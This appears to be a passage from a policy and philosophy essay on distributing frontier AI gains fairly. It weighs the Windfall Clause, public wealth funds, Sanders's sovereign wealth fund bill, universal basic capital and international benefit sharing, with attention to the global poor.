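The same episode supports one reply to critics of AI companies, that governments can dominate people too. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers, and a government department stopped it. By July the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. In mid-October the government had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear whether the framework would let developers share models with foreign governments.

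Pettit would agree that states can dominate. In his view, a government avoids this only if the people under its power have some control over how it uses that power, for instance through elections, published laws and courts. Americans have some such control over the Commerce Department, and foreigners have almost none. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in statute. Such a process would make the power less arbitrary for the company and for American users. A Malawian clinic would also gain from published rules, but it would have no vote on them and perhaps no standing to challenge them.

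Public ownership has a similar weakness. Furendal concedes that nationalising Silicon Valley might empower Americans while leaving most of the world without influence. Public ownership could also make a government a worse regulator. Suppose the public owned a fifth of an AI company worth $1 trillion, and a safety rule would cut its value by 10 percent. The rule would cost the public $20 billion, and a minister who had promised to spend the dividends would be tempted to drop it. A ruling party could also use its board seats to reward supporters or to watch its opponents.

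These risks are a good argument against putting a single ministry in charge of frontier AI, but a weaker one against a property-owning democracy, in which many separate funds, cooperatives and households hold the capital. Dispersed owners can be passive, though, as the shareholders of large companies often are, and then the managers keep most of the power.

### Benefits for people in severe poverty

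A mother whose child has malaria may care much more about getting the medicine than about who owns the company that discovered it. Rawls could accept that, because he gave the basic liberties priority only where conditions allow people to exercise them effectively. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he also suggested that meeting citizens' basic needs may have to come before equal liberty.

Accepting help from a benefactor who could stop giving can also be reasonable. Amodei credits the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme, with helping to save tens of millions of lives. PEPFAR's help proved insecure in January 2025, when the American government paused foreign aid and some clinics closed before a waiver allowed treatment to resume. The patients' dependence was a harm, but refusing the drugs twenty years earlier to avoid it would have been far worse.

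Poor people may care a great deal about political liberty. Amartya Sen pointed to India's 1977 election, in which one of the world's poorest electorates voted out a government that had suspended basic rights. He also argued that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because rulers who face elections and criticism have strong reasons to prevent one.

Severe poverty also gives AI companies a weaker defence than it seems to, because the people who gain medicines from AI are mostly not the people who lose political influence. A Malawian who takes a drug that AI helped to discover gives up no vote in Malawi and never had one in the United States. When an American company's owners dominate American politics, the people who lose political equality are mostly Americans, few of whom are as poor as she is. Her need for the drug could excuse that loss only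 if the company needed its political influence to supply the drug, but a company can sell malaria drugs cheaply in Malawi and still accept strict limits on its election spending at home.

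## Ways to bind developers to share the gains

A company that sells malaria drugs cheaply in Malawi this year can raise the price next year. A defender of concentration can admit this and still argue that concentrated development is acceptable *if* something guarantees the worst-off their share. This narrower defence supports arrangement C in the earlier example, where sharing is binding, but no longer supports B, where it is not.

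The guarantee has to specify who pays, who receives, what triggers payment and who can sue if the money does not arrive. It also has to hold up if the owners become strong enough to cancel it, or if competition leaves so little profit that a share is worth almost nothing. Both developments are quite likely if AI succeeds.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the best-known private scheme. While enormous profits are still unlikely, an AI company would sign a contract to donate part of them if it ever earns them. Its donation each year would depend on its pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

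| Part of the company's profit, as a share of gross world product | Share of that part it must donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The brackets work like those of an income tax. Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion and 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion. On the remaining $2.32 trillion it owes 20 percent, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. Divided among the poorest tenth of ten billion people, that would be about $490 each.

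These thresholds are very high. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company with $1 trillion in annual profit would owe only $8.8 billion, less than 1 percent of that profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the brackets as an illustration, and a real contract could set them lower.

The money would go to a "distributor", an organisation that signs the contract with the company and could therefore sue it. O'Keefe and colleagues treat worldwide distribution as the sensible default but leave open whether poor countries should get more, so the global poor are eligible under this scheme but have no particular claim.

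Companies might sign because signing early is cheap. In a shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. They put the expected cost, discounted to 2019, at about $650 million, around 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. A discount rate of exactly 10 percent would make it about $1 billion, which a large company could still afford. The low cost also helps under American law, because courts judge a donation by what directors could expect when they agreed to it.

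That argument weakens as the windfall gets closer, so the companies most likely to owe something have the least reason to sign. If a company had a 20 percent chance of owing the same sum every year, starting in fifteen years, signing would cost it well over $200 billion in today's money. Its directors would find it much harder to tell shareholders that the contract was a modest investment in goodwill.

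A signatory might also try to avoid paying. It could book its profits in a subsidiary, so the contract would have to cover the whole corporate group. It could sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that other loopholes probably remain.

The race between developers is a harder problem. Investors who expect a signatory to give away a tenth of a windfall will pay less for its shares, so a rival that hasn't signed can raise money more cheaply and may win. The proposed remedy is to pay the distributor in shares instead of cash, and let the company sell new investors *preferred* shares, whose holders are paid first. This protects the company but leaves less for the poor. If the company pays out $100 billion and preferred shareholders are entitled to the first $80 billion, the distributor can claim only part of the remaining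 $20 billion.

A company that owed these sums would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues fear it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, or defeat every lawsuit. They suggest that the company pay the distributor's legal fees and give the distributor access to any AI that would help in court. Both measures would help in an ordinary dispute, but a company that could intimidate a court could also withhold the AI.

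The Clause also raises far less money if several companies share the market. Suppose AI profits come to 3 percent of world output, or $3.6 trillion today.

| Equal companies sharing the profit | Total owed under the Clause |
|---|---|
| 1 | $491 billion |
| 2 | $262 billion |
| 4 | $31 billion |

Total profits are the same in each row, but with four companies none earns enough to reach the 20 percent bracket. A contract could avoid this by setting thresholds for the whole industry, but it would still need the right signatories. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, the long-run gains go to owners of hardware, so a Clause signed only by developers that rent their chips might collect very little.

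### OpenAI's public wealth fund

In April 2026 OpenAI, which had earlier helped fund the research on the Windfall Clause, proposed a government-run Public Wealth Fund for the United States. AI companies would provide part of the starting money. According to The Decoder, the fund would buy long-term assets in AI companies and the wider economy and pass the returns to citizens. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes OpenAI's promise that the fund would cover "every citizen", including people with no investments.

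Buying assets across the whole economy is a sensible way to protect the fund against competition among AI developers. If competition drove AI prices down to cost, AI shares would fall, but hospitals, shops and factories would get cheap AI, and the fund would own part of the companies that gained.

However, nothing obliges OpenAI or anyone else to pay into the fund until Congress passes a law. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". They are also mainly for Americans. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says the solutions "must ultimately be global", but a fund for American citizens would pay nothing to Malawians.

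OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announces grants, awarded in August, to 14 independent projects that will study these and related questions. One grant went to the Windfall Trust, which is setting up groups of economists and policy experts in several countries and another group on international coordination. Other projects will examine how taxes should change and how to spread ownership of productive assets. The projects are in the United States, the European Union, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea, and none is in Africa.

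OpenAI is giving a total of $1 million in grants, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $1 million every two hours on research computing in 2024. The grants may still produce useful work, since a good tax proposal does not cost much to write, but they fund research and do not distribute any of the gains.

OpenAI has also reportedly discussed giving the American government a 5 percent stake in the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At OpenAI's $850 billion valuation, the stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 per American. If it paid out 5 percent of its value each year, each person would receive a little over $6 a year.

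A public stake could also bind the government to the company, since ownership gives a government a reason to go easy on it. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and poor profits. The stake would therefore strengthen the company's private owners at a fairly low price.

### Sanders's bill and other public stakes

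Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants a stake ten times as large. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and put the shares in a public fund. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since paying out 5 percent of $7 trillion would distribute $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

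The bill is unusual in transferring power as well as income. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought harmful, which partly answers Furendal's objection that redistribution leaves the owners in charge. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, so the arrangement depends heavily on the president and Senate of the day.

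*Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* (Leddy) explains that the tax applies once a company's yearly receipts from AI exceed $200 million. Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI business from the rest within 90 days. New companies would owe the tax when they reached the same threshold, Newsday reports. The threshold creates a cliff that the Windfall Clause avoids. Suppose a start-up worth $10 billion has receipts of $199 million. Selling another $2 million of AI would cost its owners $5 billion in shares, so they would have a strong reason to stop growing or sell the company first. Established developers would pay once and might then face fewer new rivals.

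If competition destroyed AI profits, the fund would shrink with them. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses, not the government. The public would have paid nothing for its shares, but a drop in the dividend from $1,000 a year to $200 would still matter to a family that had come to rely on it.

Sanders argues that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity", yet the fund would pay only people in America. If humanity supplied the knowledge, a fairer division would include people in other countries. The same $350 billion would come to about $44 each if divided among the world's eight billion people, or nearly $440 each if it went only to the poorest tenth.

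Republicans are also considering ways to give the public a share in AI companies. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump planned to discuss public equity with AI companies, having already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM. Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favours a sovereign wealth fund, while Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, would use AI shares to fund "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for American children. None of these plans has a stated size, and all of them concern Americans.

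### Redistribution and predistribution

Vice-President J. D. Vance has said that Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Predistribution spreads the sources of income, such as shares or education, so that the market itself produces a more equal result, whereas redistribution taxes people's income after they earn it and gives the money to others. Rawls's property-owning democracy relies mainly on predistribution.

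In a good year, a tax on AI companies' profits and a public fund that owns shares in them can raise the same amount. If the companies make $100 billion for their owners, a 40 percent tax raises $40 billion, and a fund with 40 percent of the shares also receives $40 billion. But the tax is easier for private owners to reverse. They can lobby to cut it to 20 percent in an ordinary budget, whereas taking back the shares would mean taking property from the public.

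Growiec and colleagues compare many such policies and favour two of them. *Universal basic capital* gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital, for instance through a fund that owns shares on their behalf. The other is a universal basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income. In their model, nearly all income under full automation goes to physical capital such as chips and robots, so a policy that draws on neither this capital nor its income has little to redistribute.

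A tax on each use of an AI model, called a token tax, does worst in the comparison. It might work well for a few years while developers earn a lot from software. But software's share of income shrinks in the long run, so the tax would eventually fall on a tiny part of the economy. Taxes on consumption look more useful during the transition because they discourage investment less. They would work less well if AI systems used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption.

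A basic income also has to grow to keep up with capital income. If capital income rose by 18 percent a year, a fixed payment that began at 10 percent of it would be worth less than 2 percent of it after ten years. Universal basic capital grows by itself. It is also the only policy in the comparison that changes who owns the capital, and it could reduce the need for high capital taxes that discourage investment. Under a tax-funded basic income, the same few people still own the capital, and Growiec and colleagues expect them to press for payments that grow more slowly than their profits.

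Their case for basic capital depends on barring people from selling their holdings. Otherwise the poor would sell first, and the rich would soon own everything again. Something similar happened in Russia after the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992. Many people who needed cash sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few investors built up large holdings.

Public ownership does not fully protect the payments either. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend. Its constitution protects the fund's principal, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Citizens would have a stronger claim if each owned a share in their own name that no legislature could redirect.

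Capital could also leave the country. To address this, Growiec and colleagues discuss basing a company's contribution to the fund on its sales in the country instead of where it is headquartered. An American developer could then avoid contributing only by giving up its American customers. The same rule would raise little in Malawi, where sales are small. Malawi also owns very little of the capital that matters, so dividing it equally would give each person almost nothing. Basic capital can help the global poor only if they own part of companies abroad.

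The comparison measures inequality, while the difference principle is about the worst-off, and the two can diverge. In the model, a country behind the technological frontier becomes more equal when foreigners own its AI and take the income abroad, because fewer of its own people get rich, but it also becomes poorer. Growiec and colleagues deliberately make no claim about how much equality is desirable, so their ranking shows which policies can still capture income from AI but doesn't show which policy is just.

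### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a way for people everywhere to own part of the leading developers without anyone giving shares away. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes one or more private companies that develop AGI, sell shares to investors worldwide and operate under rules set by their home governments. Bostrom compares this favourably with projects modelled on the Manhattan Project or CERN, because it can use existing company law and stock markets instead of a new treaty organisation, and because foreigners who own shares in the winning company have less reason to fear or sabotage it.

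Under this model, investors buy shares voluntarily and receive dividends if the company makes a profit. They can enforce their rights through ordinary courts, which have long experience with shareholders' claims.

It does much less for people without savings. If AI shares rise tenfold, a farmer who managed to invest $20 gains $180, and a fund manager who invested $20 million gains $180 million. A poor country's government could buy shares for its citizens, but it would have to take the money from clinics or schools. The price would also already include much of the expected gain, so someone who buys at a fair price only gets a reasonable return for the risk. To include the worst-off, somebody else would have to buy the shares for them.

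A strong owner could undermine the scheme by selling shares that carry few votes, as several technology companies already do. The home government could go further and freeze foreigners' holdings, leaving them to rely on that government's courts. If competition removed the profits, shareholders would lose money, and a poor country that had invested its savings would be worse off than if it had not taken part. In October, Cameron (2026) wrote in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that OpenAI and Anthropic were approaching multi-trillion-dollar share offerings. Offerings on that scale would open ownership to far more people, but at prices that assume enormous success.

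### Sharing across borders

The schemes described so far distribute money or company shares. A 2025 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues), considers two other things that rich countries and AI companies could share with poorer countries: access to finished models, and the resources needed to build them, such as chips, data and trained staff. For a clinic in Malawi, these forms of sharing would differ roughly as follows.

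| What others share | What the clinic could do | What happens if the sharing stops |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Hire a nurse, buy drugs or pay for an AI service | It keeps what it has bought but loses the income |
| Access to a model | Use the model immediately, if it has power and internet | It loses the service, unless it runs an open-weight copy |
| Capacity to build models | Wait several years for a local university to build a suitable one | The country keeps the skills and, for a while, the chips |

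Money is the most flexible of the three and is probably the best choice for a family that needs food. Providing access costs the developer little, because an existing model can serve another clinic for the price of running it. Building capacity is slow and expensive and may never bring a small country to the frontier, but it gives people some control over how the technology develops. The three can work together, as when money pays for the electricity a university needs to run its chips.

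Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing can reinforce the dependence it is meant to reduce. A donor may forbid the recipient to develop a competing model, or require it to use only the donor's cloud service. Even generous terms can leave the recipient worse off than if it had never accepted, if the donor later withdraws. Suppose a health ministry stops training radiologists because a foreign company reads its X-rays free of charge. If the company leaves after ten years, the country has neither the service nor the radiologists it would have trained.

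Governments have selfish reasons to share, which may make sharing more likely but affects who benefits. Some want allies, export markets or support for restrictions on a rival's chips. Others could offer access in return for following safety rules, as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme did with civilian nuclear technology. A country with minerals or a useful vote may get good terms, while a very poor country with little to offer may get nothing. A country that receives help in exchange for its loyalty can also lose that help if it shifts its allegiance.

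A country that expects a fair share of the gains has less to fear from coming second in the AI race, so it may take fewer risks to come first. But Dennis and colleagues point out that sharing the technology itself could bring a lagging country close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile. Sharing money instead avoids this problem, unless the recipient spends it on chips.

If competition eliminated AI profits, there would be little money to share, but access to AI would become very cheap. Countries with electricity, internet connections and skilled people would then gain a great deal without any sharing scheme, while countries without them would get neither the money nor the AI services. This supports the recommendation by Dennis and colleagues that people who want to help poor countries start now by funding basic digital infrastructure and useful applications. Such help carries little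 risk and remains valuable whichever companies win the market.

The sums on offer are small. In 2024 the United States announced a $100 million partnership for AI access and training in developing countries. That is about 14 cents for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. No international court could have forced the American government to continue the partnership.

### Legal force in late 2026

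None of these schemes yet obliges a frontier developer to share its gains. A Windfall Clause would probably be a valid contract under American law, but no frontier developer has publicly signed one. OpenAI's public wealth fund is still only a proposal. Bostrom's model would use existing shareholder rights, but no law requires a developer to open its ownership to people around the world, including the poor.

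Sanders's bill would have legal force if Congress passed it, but it had no official cosponsors when he introduced it. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that in August the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional. The American constitution requires fair payment when the government takes private property, so a court might have to decide whether making a company hand over half its shares is a tax or a taking. A voluntary stake would avoid that question, but the government would still need somewhere to hold it. Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warning that the United States has no formal sovereign wealth fund and that an executive order cannot create one.

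Developers must already pay corporate income tax on their profits, and OpenAI's nonprofit legally owns a 26 percent stake in the company, which replaced the earlier profit cap. Neither the tax nor the stake directs a fixed amount to the worst-off at home or abroad. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but that is a personal pledge. As of late 2026, the conditional defence therefore justifies an arrangement that does not yet exist.

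A developer could bind itself most easily before selling shares to the public. It could write a rule for sharing its gains into its corporate charter, let an outside body enforce the rule, and require that body's consent to any change. Investors would then pay a price that reflected the rule. If the company waited until after the sale, it would have to ask shareholders to give up profits they had already paid for.
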